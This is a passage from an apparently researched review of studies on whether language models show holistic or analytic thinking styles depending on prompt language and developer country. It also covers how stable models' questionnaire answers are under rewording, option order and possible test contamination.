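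The slogans show that language can change a recommendation, which matters to anyone who uses a chatbot for marketing. They are weaker evidence about thinking style. A human consultant who got the request in Chinese would probably assume the customers were Chinese, and might recommend the family slogan to sell more insurance. A consultant with any thinking style could do this.

In an analysis they call exploratory, Lu and colleagues then kept the prompts in English but added "You are an average person born and living in China." The models' answers became more interdependent and more holistic, and closely resembled their answers to Chinese prompts. The models could therefore produce the pattern without any Chinese text in the prompt. A Chinese prompt may work in much the same way, as a hint about who is asking or who should be answering.

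### Eight newer models

Sun and Wang accept that the two models' answers differed between languages but doubt that the differences reflect stable tendencies. They object that the study had few items, covered only two models and did not publish its items or prompts, so nobody could repeat it exactly. Many of the tests appear in published papers, so the models may have been trained on them. Only the attribution task used unpublished material. Sun and Wang also object to giving questionnaires about the self to a program that has no self, and to attributing the shift to culture without ruling out other causes, such as imbalances in the training data.

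Eight models answered items written for the study, in both English and Chinese, at temperature 0: GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 from American companies, and Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3-30B from Chinese ones. The table shows how far the average answer moved from English to Chinese.

| Experiment | Items per language | Scale | Average shift | p-value | Models with a significant shift |
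|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Will a situation improve? | 60 | 0 to 1 | +0.005 | 0.15 | DeepSeek (+0.025), Qwen (+0.015) |
| 2. What caused the behaviour? | 30 vignettes, 4 ratings each | 1 to 7 | +0.02 | 0.24 | Qwen (+0.57), GPT (−0.18), ERNIE (−0.18) |
| 3. Does the conclusion follow? | 30 | Yes or no | 0.00 | 1.00 | None |
| 4. How will a relationship develop? | 30 | 1 to 7 | −0.004 | 0.92 | GPT (+0.23), Kimi (−0.30) |

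The study was large enough for its non-significant results to be informative. The p-values imply that the average shift was probably no more than 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Experiment 1, and no more than 0.08 points in either direction on a scale from 1 to 7 in Experiment 4. These limits are somewhat too narrow because they treat every item and model as independent, but they still leave little room for a medium-sized effect that all eight models share.

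The averages could still hide real shifts in individual models. In Experiment 4, GPT rated the predictions as likelier in Chinese, which is the expected direction (p = 0.017), while Kimi rated them as less likely (p = 0.005). But if none of the eight models had a language effect, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be about 34 percent (1 − 0.95⁸). A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.006. Only Kimi's shift meets that threshold, and it goes against the expected direction.

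Sun and Wang also tried four versions of the overlapping-circles task. Only ERNIE answered differently in the two languages, and Sun and Wang ran no statistical test because there were so few items.

### The sentence about people changing

The largest effect in these experiments came from a sentence added to some of the prompts. In Experiment 1, the models read about a situation, such as two people in conflict, and estimated the chance that it would improve. Adding the sentence "People often grow, adapt, and change as time passes" raised the estimates by an average of 0.165, about 30 times the effect of language. The added sentence accounted for 54 percent of the variation in the estimates, compared with 0.02 percent for language.

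Sun and Wang take this as evidence that a prompt's wording matters far more than its language. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the sentence contains relevant information. Anyone who hears that people often change should give a higher estimate, whatever their language or cognitive style.

The prompt also included a worked example, which contained the sentence about people changing, scored the situation 0.7, and explained that the mention of growth and change made improvement likely. Each item carried the label "change_framed" or "neutral". Some of the 54 percent may therefore come from models copying the example. The example could also have shrunk any language effect, since a model that has just seen a score of 0.7 may stay near it in both languages.

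A bigger problem is that Sun and Wang present Experiment 1 as a replication of the three collectivism questionnaires, but whether two people will settle a disagreement isn't a question about putting the group first. It is closer to the original questions about change, but it mixes expecting change with optimism, because the models estimated only the chance that things would improve. The experiment gives good evidence that prompt language barely affects this kind of forecast in these eight models, but it doesn't test the original finding about collectivism.

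### Could the other experiments have missed an effect?

Experiment 2 is the closest match to the attribution task of Lu and colleagues, and its scoring may have hidden the effect it was looking for. After each vignette, a model rated four statements, some blaming the person's character and others the circumstances. The shifts that Sun and Wang report are all whole multiples of 1/120, so each seems to come from averaging all 120 ratings together (30 vignettes × 4 statements). They don't describe reversing the ratings for the statements about character. Without that step, a change of style can vanish from the average, as in this invented example:

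| | Character as cause | Circumstances as cause | Average of all ratings | Circumstances minus character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | −1 |
| Chinese | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | +1 |

This model explains behaviour by character in English and by circumstances in Chinese, as the theory predicts, but its overall average doesn't change. The same scoring would make Qwen's shift of +0.57 hard to interpret, because Qwen might have agreed more with every statement in Chinese, which would be a response habit rather than a thinking style. Sun and Wang have published their data, so other researchers can check this by scoring the two kinds of statement separately.

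The instructions for Experiment 2 could also have reduced a difference between languages. They told the models to rely only on information in the scenario, to make no assumptions about unstated details such as cultural background, and to answer 4, the neutral rating, if the scenario gave too little evidence. But attribution tasks work because the scenario leaves the cause open and respondents fill the gap in their usual way. Neutral ratings would also shrink the average difference. For example, if half of a model's ratings were 4 in both languages, a difference of 0.4 points in the other half would average out to 0.2 overall.

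Sun and Wang also describe Experiment 2 as asking for the answers of an "average Chinese person". In the original study, Lu and colleagues found that such a role made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so if the English prompts included it, the language effect should largely disappear. Sun and Wang ran another version without any role and report no significant difference between the versions, which makes the role a less likely explanation. But if both versions averaged the ratings in the same way, a change of style might not have shown up in that comparison either.

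The syllogisms in Experiment 3 are hard to interpret for a different reason. The methods section describes arguments that agree or conflict with collectivist values, but the results section describes knowledge questions and reasoning questions. The proportion of correct answers for individual models is between 0.32 and 0.47. Guessing on a yes/no question gets about half right, and leading models of 2025 should have done much better than that on simple logic. Perhaps the score is something other than accuracy, or the answer key followed a standard other than formal validity. One summary says the models judged whether a conclusion was intuitively acceptable, and another says they judged whether it followed logically. The discrepancy matters because cognitive styles are supposed to differ in how people weigh those two things.

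One result from Experiment 3 holds despite these doubts, because it doesn't depend on what the answers were supposed to measure. For models such as Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, between 87 and 93 percent of the answers were the same in both languages, so only two to four of the 30 answers changed. That is hard to reconcile with a strong general tendency to reason differently in Chinese.

Experiment 4 is the best evidence against a general language effect. Much like the original study, it had the models rate statements about the future of relationships on a simple scale, but it used 30 items instead of four. The models again had to rely on the details in the scenario, but their average ratings ranged from 3.07 to 3.93, so they weren't just answering 4 to everything. It is unclear whether all the statements predicted change. If some predicted that a relationship would stay the same, the shifts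 for the two kinds of statement would partly cancel out. The published data could also settle this question.

In every experiment, the models had to give reasons for their answers, which the original study didn't require. Sun and Wang wanted to encourage more deliberate responses. But cognitive style is a habit, and some of these habits fade when people pay attention. For example, Koreans and Americans reasoned alike about eagles and penguins once the experimenters had drawn attention to how typical the birds were. A test that makes respondents deliberate could therefore remove a real difference in style. It's uncertain how much that happened here. In the printed example, the score comes before the reason, and a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the written reason couldn't have influenced the score. The instruction to justify the score might still have affected it.

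### Can both studies be right?

Sun and Wang included GPT and ERNIE as controls, but they tested newer versions (GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5) than Lu and colleagues had (gpt-4-1106-preview and ERNIE 3.5). The two studies share no model versions and no test items, apart from an image in the circles task. Both results could be right if the effect occurred in the two older models on a small set of questions but isn't general.

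That seems the most likely reading. Both older models shifted in the predicted direction on all seven tests, which is unlikely to be due to chance or bad translation. But if Chinese text reliably made language models more holistic, the eight models in Experiment 4 should have shown some sign of it, even with imperfect questions. The triad results also suggest that the effect isn't reliable. Mainland students made more relational pairings in Chinese, but *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* reports almost identical scores for models in the two languages.

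*Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original paper, declined the critique. Sun and Wang quote the journal as replying that the critique did not further clarify the original study or "fundamentally challenge or criticize its conclusions to the extent we look for". The journal was describing what it wants from a critique and didn't say which study is right about language. Zhang and Lu spoke to Dolan for an article published in January 2026, which doesn't mention the critique. They said they expected similar patterns in other models but urged caution about generalising to other models or versions.

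### Language and nationality pull apart

If a Chinese prompt works only as a hint that the user is Chinese, the language should stop mattering once the user states their country. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a disagreement with a manager. The most useful comparison was between prompts that named the same country, for example with "I am from India", but were written in either English or the local language. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

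| Model | Shift from English to the local language | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.14 (more collectivist) | 0.017 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.09 (more individualist) | 0.097 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.14 (more individualist) | 0.034 |

Claude's answers shifted in the direction that Lu and colleagues would expect, and Gemini's shifted the other way. Averaged over the three models, the shift is only +0.03. With three tests, the usual correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.0167. Claude's p-value is just above that, and Gemini's is well above it. The scoring models may also have contributed to the shifts, because they read advice in different languages and might judge the same advice differently in Hindi and in English. Jeripity Venkata measured values in advice, not thinking style, and pooled several languages, so this is indirect evidence about Chinese. It suggests that a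 language effect found in one model doesn't reliably predict the effect in another.

Language can still change some judgements considerably. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 expressed more stigma about mental illness in Chinese than in English. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports an experiment in which GPT-4o's average score for the likelihood of recommending a therapist was 81 when the message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese.

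That experiment also varied whether the person described in the message was a native Chinese speaker living in China or a native English speaker living in the United States. GPT-4o rated the person's depression as slightly more severe when the person was Chinese (68.6 against 66.3), but slightly less severe when the message was in Chinese (66.7 against 68.2). Because these effects were opposite, the Chinese language didn't act merely as a cue that the person was Chinese, at least for this judgement.

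## Do Chinese and American models differ, and do picture tasks agree with text tasks?

A model's answers might depend on its country of origin as well as on the language of the question. A Chinese company may train its models on more Chinese text than an American company does, and its staff decide what counts as a good reply. If this makes its models more holistic, they should give more holistic answers than American models even when both answer in the same language.

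Hu, Peng and colleagues, in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, published in January 2026, varied origin and language separately. Their American programs were OpenAI's GPT-4o and its image generator DALL-E 3. The Chinese ones were Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and its image generator iRAG-1.0. GPT-4o and ERNIE answered questions and described pictures, while the image generators drew them. Each program did its tasks 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese, at temperature 1. Four of the eight tasks measured cognitive style:

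- Drawing: produce a landscape with a house, a tree, a river, a person and a horizon, plus anything else. In earlier research, East Asians added more objects than North Americans and drew higher horizons.
- Description: describe a scene in detail. The score is the number of background objects mentioned.
- Attribution: read about a colleague who keeps turning up late during an important project, and rate ten possible causes. Some concern the individual and others the group.
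- Triads: choose the two most closely related of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog.

In this table of average scores, higher is more holistic in every row except the one for individual causes.

| Measure | American programs | Chinese programs | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra objects drawn | 11.53 | 8.10 | 8.91 | 10.71 |
| Horizon height (pixels) | 533 | 520 | 530 | 523 |
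| Background objects described | 8.66 | 12.31 | 10.90 | 10.06 |
| Individual causes (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 4.75 | 4.74 | 4.68 |
| Collective causes (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 3.17 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Triads | 8.10 | 6.04 | 7.04 | 7.10 |

The American programs were more holistic in their drawings and on the triads, while the Chinese programs were more holistic in their descriptions and, on balance, in attribution. The two picture tasks gave opposite results, and so did the two text tasks, so the split isn't between pictures and text.

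### The triads

GPT-4o made more relational pairings than ERNIE, though the theory would predict more from a Chinese respondent than an American one. The score is relational pairings minus categorical ones, as in Ji and colleagues' study of bilingual students. If the models' test also used ten triads, as Ji's did, GPT-4o paired things by relation about 90 percent of the time and ERNIE about 80 percent. The most relational group of students in Ji's first study had an average score of only 4.64. Different triads could explain some of the gap between models and students, but ERNIE still scored above that group, so scoring lower than GPT-4o is little evidence of a Western style.

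The average score was almost the same in both prompt languages, at 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models learned the same relations between these concepts in both languages. But each model's scores differed by language. ERNIE scored 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English, while GPT-4o scored 8.90 in Chinese and 7.30 in English. GPT-4o's scores are calculated from the reported averages and ERNIE's scores, since both models contributed equally to each average (for Chinese, 2 × 7.10 − 5.30 = 8.90).

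| | English prompts | Chinese prompts | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.30 | 8.90 | +1.60 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 6.78 | 5.30 | −1.48 |
| Average | 7.04 | 7.10 | +0.06 |

The averages are nearly identical, but the two models shifted in opposite directions. GPT-4o became more relational in Chinese by almost exactly as much as the mainland students in Beijing (1.61 points), while ERNIE became less relational by a similar amount. The published t for ERNIE's shift is 7.7, and the same method gives about 9.4 for GPT-4o's. Sampling chance is therefore unlikely to explain either shift, so language can affect a model's triad score.

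Most of the difference between the models also comes from the Chinese prompts. GPT-4o led by 3.60 points in Chinese and 0.52 in English. Changing one triad from a categorical to a relational pairing moves the score by 2 points, so the English gap equals about a quarter of one triad. Each model's score also shifts by less than one triad between languages. A single item whose Chinese translation the two models interpreted differently could have produced much of this pattern.

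These results also bear on the conflicting findings of 2023. The prompt asked for the "two most closely related items", much the same wording that Atari and colleagues used when they got Western-looking answers from GPT. The answers here were overwhelmingly relational, so that wording doesn't push every model towards categories.

### Explaining a colleague's lateness

Attribution is the only one of the four tasks on which origin and language both had the predicted effect, though it takes a subtraction to see it. ERNIE gave higher ratings than GPT-4o to collective causes, as expected, but also to individual ones. Hu and colleagues consider this a contradiction, because people who favour one kind of explanation usually favour the other less. But a habit of giving higher ratings would also raise both scores, and subtracting the individual average from the collective one cancels it out:

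GPT-4o: 2.81 − 4.67 = −1.86

ERNIE: 3.17 − 4.75 = −1.58

ERNIE's answers therefore lean 0.28 points further towards collective causes. The same subtraction gives −1.81 for English prompts and −1.63 for Chinese ones, a shift of 0.18 points. Both models' answers still attribute the lateness mainly to the individual.

These small differences come from a single story whose English and Chinese versions differ slightly. In the English version, a colleague called "Z" "consistently showed up late", while in the Chinese version, Xiao Li, an ordinary way to refer to a younger colleague, is "often" late for meetings. Consistent lateness suggests a character flaw more strongly than frequent lateness, so the wording alone could lower the Chinese ratings for individual causes. But it should have lowered them for both models, and only ERNIE's ratings fell significantly, by a little under 0.2 points.

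The task comes from research by Menon and others on whether people attribute events to the dispositions of individuals or of groups. Someone who blames a lazy team instead of a lazy worker is still explaining behaviour by character, so collective causes aren't quite the same as situational ones.

The same study found an extreme rating habit in one of its emotion tasks, which asked models to rate how often they would ideally like to have various feelings. When asked in English, ERNIE gave pleasant, low-energy feelings such as calm the maximum rating of 5 in all 100 runs. Such uniform ratings can't reveal a cultural preference. Hu and colleagues attribute them to a "service persona" that models acquire when developers train them to be helpful. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, because it included no version of ERNIE without such training.

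### Drawing a scene and describing one

DALL-E 3 added about three more objects to its landscapes than iRAG-1.0 did, whereas ERNIE mentioned nearly four more background objects than GPT-4o when describing a scene. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models are inconsistent across pictures and text, but different models did the two tasks. DALL-E 3 may differ from GPT-4o because it was trained separately, even though the same company made both. To test consistency, researchers would need a single model that both draws scenes and describes them.

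The number of objects in a description also depends on its length. Suppose one model writes 200 words and mentions 12 background objects, while another writes 100 words and mentions 8. The first gets the higher score, but the second mentions more background objects per word. Hu and colleagues suggest that wordiness explains why English prompts produced more objects than Chinese ones. Wordiness could also explain ERNIE's lead over GPT-4o, which they describe as consistent with East Asian attention to detail.

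Masuda and Nisbett's study of underwater scenes, which inspired this task, counted details about the main fish as well as the background, which gave it a check on wordiness. The test of GPT-4o and ERNIE lacked this check because its scoring instructions excluded the three large fish in the foreground and covered only the background.

Horizon height doesn't depend on wordiness, but the two image generators differed by only about 1.3 percent of the picture's height (14 of 1,024 pixels), and both put the horizon close to the middle. The difference between languages was half as large and not statistically significant.

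Other models did the scoring, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Max judging the drawings and DeepSeek-V3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet judging the descriptions. Using an American and a Chinese judge for each task is a sensible precaution, but the researchers didn't check the scores against human ones. They also instructed the judges in the language of the original prompt. Chinese prompts yielded 1.8 more objects per drawing, but part of that difference could come from the judges counting more finely when instructed in Chinese. Scoring every drawing with the same instructions would settle this.

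*Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares picture descriptions from models trained in Japanese with those from models trained in English. A description counts as analytic if it centres on the main object, such as a cat, and as holistic if it emphasises the broader scene. The largest image set had 5,000 photographs, and three smaller sets showed Japanese subjects. The Japanese models were more holistic and the English ones more analytic, as the theory predicts.

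That result is compatible with GPT-4o and ERNIE mentioning more background in English. The experimenters changed only the prompt for those two models, whereas the Japanese and English models differed in their training. Models usually learn to describe pictures by training on captions, so a Japanese model may have learned how Japanese people write captions. This would be a real cultural difference in its output, but it may not extend to how the model sorts objects or explains behaviour.

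### One company for each country

Even a large, consistent difference between GPT-4o and ERNIE wouldn't establish a difference between American and Chinese models. OpenAI and Baidu may also differ in the size of their models, their training text and how they teach a model to respond. Because the experiment includes only one company from each country, it can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of nationality, even with 100 runs of each model.

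Models from the same country can differ a lot. Tang, Zeng and Dong (2025), in *Unveiling Cultural Cognition in AI*, gave 11 models a 32-item questionnaire about individualism and collectivism and scaled the scores to a maximum of 100. On collectivism, GPT-4o scored 66.2, the Chinese model ERNIE 3.5 scored 60.0, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company as GPT-4o, scored 85.0. The four proprietary American models differed from each other by 10 points on average, so the 6.2-point gap between GPT-4o and ERNIE is not evidence of a national difference. The American model also scored higher of the two, which is the opposite of what one would expect from their home cultures.

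That questionnaire measures values, but the same problem arises with cognitive-style tests. In Sun and Wang's attribution experiment, GPT and ERNIE shifted by the same amount between English and Chinese, while Qwen, another Chinese model, shifted in the opposite direction.

### Evidence that models match their home culture

Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, found results much closer to the simple expectation. They gave multiple-choice questions, without worked examples, to versions 3.5 and 4 of both ChatGPT and Baidu's ErnieBot, and compared the answers with established psychological scales of culture. Both the American and the Chinese models largely reflected the norms, values and "cognitive tendencies" of the culture their training data came from.

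The models were older than GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, which may explain part of the disagreement. Tan's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *AI and creativity*, had already reported the same finding in November 2024, so the tests probably date from that year or earlier. Chinese and American models could have become more alike since then, or changed in other ways. Hu and colleagues think models are converging, but acknowledge that they didn't compare successive versions of any model.

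Age can't be the whole explanation. Jin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and found both more holistic than the average person, which isn't what we'd expect of models whose home culture is American. Their results and Tan's could both be right, because a model that "largely" matches its home culture might do so on most questions about norms and values but not on the triads.

The conclusion also depends on whether the models are compared with people or with each other. Suppose that Americans average 4.5 on a holism scale and Chinese people average 5.0. If ChatGPT scores 4.7 and ErnieBot 4.8, each is closer to its home country's average, and a researcher could report that both match their cultures. Another researcher who compared the two models directly would find a difference of only 0.1 and might conclude that origin hardly matters.

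Lu and colleagues found that older versions of both GPT and ERNIE were more holistic in Chinese, so researchers who test each model only in its home language may also mistake an effect of language for a difference between models. Hu's design avoids this problem.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether people solve tasks better with an AI model that shares their cultural background. In an experiment, people with a matching model produced more useful solutions to local tasks, but not more novel ones. The match made no difference on global tasks. The researchers attribute the benefit to flow, the experience of being absorbed in an activity. A field study using reports from supervisors and their subordinates gave the same results.

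This is a reason for companies to care where a model comes from, but it is weak evidence about cognitive style. Someone devising a plan for customers in Singapore would benefit from a model with more knowledge of Singapore, whether or not its cognitive style is holistic. A difference in local knowledge would also explain why the advantage disappeared on global tasks.

### Values and thinking style can come apart

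It is tempting to treat a model with American values as an analytic thinker. GPT-4o shows why this is unsafe. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, gave six models a 24-question survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede, who compared national cultures on dimensions such as individualism and attitudes to authority. They calculated six scores for each model and added up the distances from a country's scores:

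distance = |difference on dimension 1| + … + |difference on dimension 6|

A total distance of 90 points or less, or an average of at most 15 per dimension, counted as a strong match. GPT-4o's answers in English were 86.5 points from the United States' scores, so they matched American values closely. Yet in English it also made more relational pairings than any group of students in Ji's first study. The survey asked about "the average person" instead of the model itself, which makes the comparison less direct, but GPT-4o's score on one test wouldn't have helped predict its score on the other.

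Models don't reliably match the national values of their country of origin either. In English, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.5 points from the United States, closer than any of the OpenAI models. GPT-4 was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75), though not close to either.

ERNIE's measured values seem to vary between studies. *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models* (Fenech-Borg, Meznaric-Kos and colleagues, 2025) found Baidu's ERNIE collectivist and an American model individualist. But in Tang's test, ERNIE 3.5 scored 73.8 for individualism and 60, the neutral score, for collectivism. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, cites earlier work in which models' values depended more on how developers had aligned them (trained them to behave) than on the developers' nationality.

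### Models released in 2026

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of holistic and analytic thinking on a model released that year. The 2026 studies of these styles used older models, including GPT-4o from 2024 and ERNIE 4.5 from 2025. Researchers have tested GPT-5.4 on personality questionnaires and on the values in its advice, but neither test measures cognitive style.

In a related experiment from April 2026, *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) found that English and Chinese speakers interpret "this" and "that" and their Chinese equivalents differently. The five models tested showed no such difference and relied on English-centred reasoning. But they also failed to make the basic distinction between near and far, so the missing cultural difference may only mean that they couldn't do the task.

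## Do the answers survive rewording, and do they predict other behaviour?

A score on a thinking-style test says little about a model if it holds only for one exact prompt. A model's answers can be stable in three senses:

- Repeat stability: the model gives the same answer when it receives the same prompt again.
- Wording stability: the answer stays the same when the experimenter rewords the question, reorders the options or changes the answer format.
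- Cross-test stability: different tests of the same trait give matching results.

The invented model in this table took each test ten times and got the same score every time, so it has perfect repeat stability but neither of the other two properties.

| Test | Score in all ten runs | Human comparison | Apparent style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AHS, where 7 means "strongly agree" | 5.4 | 4.87 | Holistic |
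| AHS, where 1 means "strongly agree" (answers converted back) | 4.5 | 4.87 | Analytic |
| Triads, share of relational pairs | 0.40 | 0.60 (American students) | Analytic |

The two versions of the AHS contain the same statements, and a habit of choosing numbers 0.9 points too high would be enough to produce the gap between their scores. Because some items are reverse-scored, the habit would change each total by only half that amount, but it would raise the score in the first version and lower it in the second. A researcher who used only the first version would report that the model is holistic, with a standard deviation of zero.

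Models often give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, 20 times each at temperature 1. On dilemmas that split people almost equally, a model still gave the same recommendation in more than 90 percent of its runs on average. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, DeepSeek-V3 rated a friend's depression at 40 out of 100 in all 200 Chinese runs. The same message in English got an average rating of 63.

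Consistency across different tests is rarer. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, GPT-4o was more holistic than ERNIE on the triads but less holistic when explaining why a colleague was late. A triad score therefore can't stand in for a model's general thinking style. People are inconsistent across such tests too.

### Option order, answer format and paraphrase

Early studies found that trivial changes to a prompt could have large effects. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* cites a 2023 study by Sclar and others, which reported that accuracy could vary by up to 76 percentage points between prompts with the same meaning. The changes were as small as an added space. *QSTN* (2025), a paper on software for giving questionnaires to models, lists a 2024 study by Dominguez-Olmedo and others among those that found biases in models' survey answers, such as favouring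 an option for its label or position. *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* compared three equivalent ways of giving a personality test to the same model, and in most cases the scores differed significantly on every trait.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) compared the size of such effects with the differences between countries. They gave 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all at temperature 0. Each question had four options, for example from "Very important" to "Not at all important". They listed the options in ascending or descending order and asked for either the option's number or its full text.

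They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, the standard deviation between 15 countries was 0.114, and the format changes often had a larger effect than this. One step on a four-point question is worth 1/3, so a model exceeds 0.114 if it moves one step in the same direction on slightly more than a third of the questions. The true shifts may be larger than the reported ones. Khan and colleagues give their measure as

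effect = |w₁ × m₁ − w₂ × m₂|

where m₁ and m₂ are the average answers in the two formats, and w₁ and w₂ are each format's share of all the answers. With equal shares, averages of 0.7 and 0.4 give an effect of 0.15, which is half the actual difference.

The comparison with countries is somewhat unfair to the models. A country's figure averages many people's answers, so it changes gradually. A model at temperature 0 gives only its most likely answer, so a drop in that answer's probability from 51 to 49 percent can move the result by a whole step. People also react to the order of options, but the experiment didn't measure how much. The result shows that a change of format can outweigh the differences in a cultural comparison, but not that models are less consistent than people.

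Khan and colleagues also tested preferences less directly, through hiring decisions. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models judged 100 pairs of letters for each of six cultural dimensions. The table shows how much four changes in method affected the judgements on two of these dimensions. Asterisks mark effects with p < 0.001.

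| Change in method | Individualist or collectivist | Long-term or short-term |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the letters, or rate each separately | 0.043 | 0.053 |
| Offer 4, 5 or 6 answer options | 0.069* | 0.067* |
| Judge as hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.293* | 0.367* |
| Give reasons first, or only a rating | 0.178 | 0.770* |

The rows with three conditions use a different formula from the rows with two, so comparisons between them are rough. Changing the role also changes more than the wording, since a hiring manager and an applicant could reasonably want different things from a letter. Asking for reasons is the change that matters most for the dispute over Chinese prompts, because Sun and Wang required reasons and Lu and colleagues did not. In the hiring test, though, the models gave their reasons before the rating, whereas in Sun and Wang's printed example the reasons come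 after it.

Adding a neutral option can remove a preference. An earlier study concluded that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. When Khan and colleagues offered four options, none of them neutral, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. When they added "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair among 11 countries.

The triad task has no neutral option either. A model that leans slightly towards relations could choose the relational pair every time at temperature 0 and score 1.0. The score measures how consistently the model leans one way, not how strongly. A slight leaning can still matter to users, because it decides which answer they see, but it is poor evidence of a deep difference in thinking. Researchers could test whether the leaning is slight by letting the model answer that both pairs fit equally well.

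Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, measured how consistent models' answers were when a question was repeated and, separately, when it was altered. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, in the original form and 11 altered forms, 25 times each, for a total of 167,400 interviews. The alterations included typing errors, synonyms, paraphrases, a reversed list of options and the removal of the "Don't know" option.

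For repeat stability they used entropy, which depends on the share p of answers that each option receives:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Entropy is 0 if all 25 answers are the same and 1 if they divide evenly between two options. The measure of wording stability is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only if the altered question produces the same proportions of answers as the original. A model that always answers "agree" to the original and always "disagree" to a paraphrase has an entropy of 0 on both, but no wording stability.

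When questions were altered, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro often reproduced their original answer proportions exactly on more than half of them. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged under 5 percent. This standard is strict, because changing one answer in 25 counts as a failure. Paraphrasing reduced exact matches more than swapping in synonyms did, and for nearly every model the largest reduction came from combining a paraphrase with reversed options. Most models also reproduced their answers less often on long scales than on short ones, so there is reason to expect less stable answers on the seven-point AHS than on triads.

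All nine models were more likely to choose an option when it came last. On a questionnaire that lists "strongly agree" last, this tendency looks like agreement bias. Reversing the list separates the two, because a model biased towards agreeing will still agree when that option comes first.

### Newer models

The effect of option order seems to have shrunk. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reversed the answer options for a group of models that included Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. With fixed answer options, the models' average scores in the two orders correlated at 0.93, and the mean shift was 0.03. Changes on single questions can cancel out in an average, so these results are better evidence about total scores than about individual answers.

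*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how easily models give in to users, also measured how consistently they answer individual items. Each model answered each item 33 times, 21 times with the options in one order and 12 times with them reversed. In 82.7 percent of model-item pairs, the model gave the same answer all 33 times. On average, the models favoured the option listed first by only 2.1 percentage points.

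GPT-5 mini, a newer model, was a clear exception in a later part of that study. It leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when it restated its view freely, but towards the last by 23.3 points when it answered yes or no. Because its bias changed direction with the answer format, a researcher can't correct for it with a single figure from another test.

The order of the questions can matter, as can the order of the answer options. Tosato and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to open models in 250 random orders at temperature 0, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation. Larger models answered more consistently, but even for models with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), answers to individual questions had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale.

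That matters less for a whole questionnaire, because random shifts partly cancel out. A standard deviation of 0.3 on a five-point scale corresponds to 0.45 on a seven-point one. If the shifts on the AHS's 24 statements were independent, the average would vary by

0.45 / √24 = 0.09

GPT-4 scored 0.14 above the human AHS average in the 2023 study, a lead small enough that question order alone could obscure it. The total score will vary more if one early answer pushes many later answers in the same direction.

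Tosato and colleagues also tried 100 paraphrases of each question. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing caused more variation than reordering. Step-by-step reasoning mostly increased the variation too, because a model could produce different arguments on different runs and reach different answers.

Context can also change scores that are stable on repetition. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), personality scores varied very little over five neutral trials but shifted when the model was placed in various locations or events. The shifts were limited for ordinary models, but AutoGen, a system that runs models as agents, scored much lower on conscientiousness in several locations.

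None of this newer work tested thinking style. It suggests that option order is a smaller concern for most models than it was in 2023, but that researchers still need to check whether paraphrasing and context change the answers.

### Have models memorised the tests?

A model may have read a published questionnaire, its scoring key and articles about the usual results. It could then reproduce what it has read, and its score would reveal little about its own habits.

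In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for prior knowledge of four questionnaires. These covered personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism, but not cognitive style. In one test, they hid the key word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it. The models did so correctly 39 percent of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79 percent of the time.

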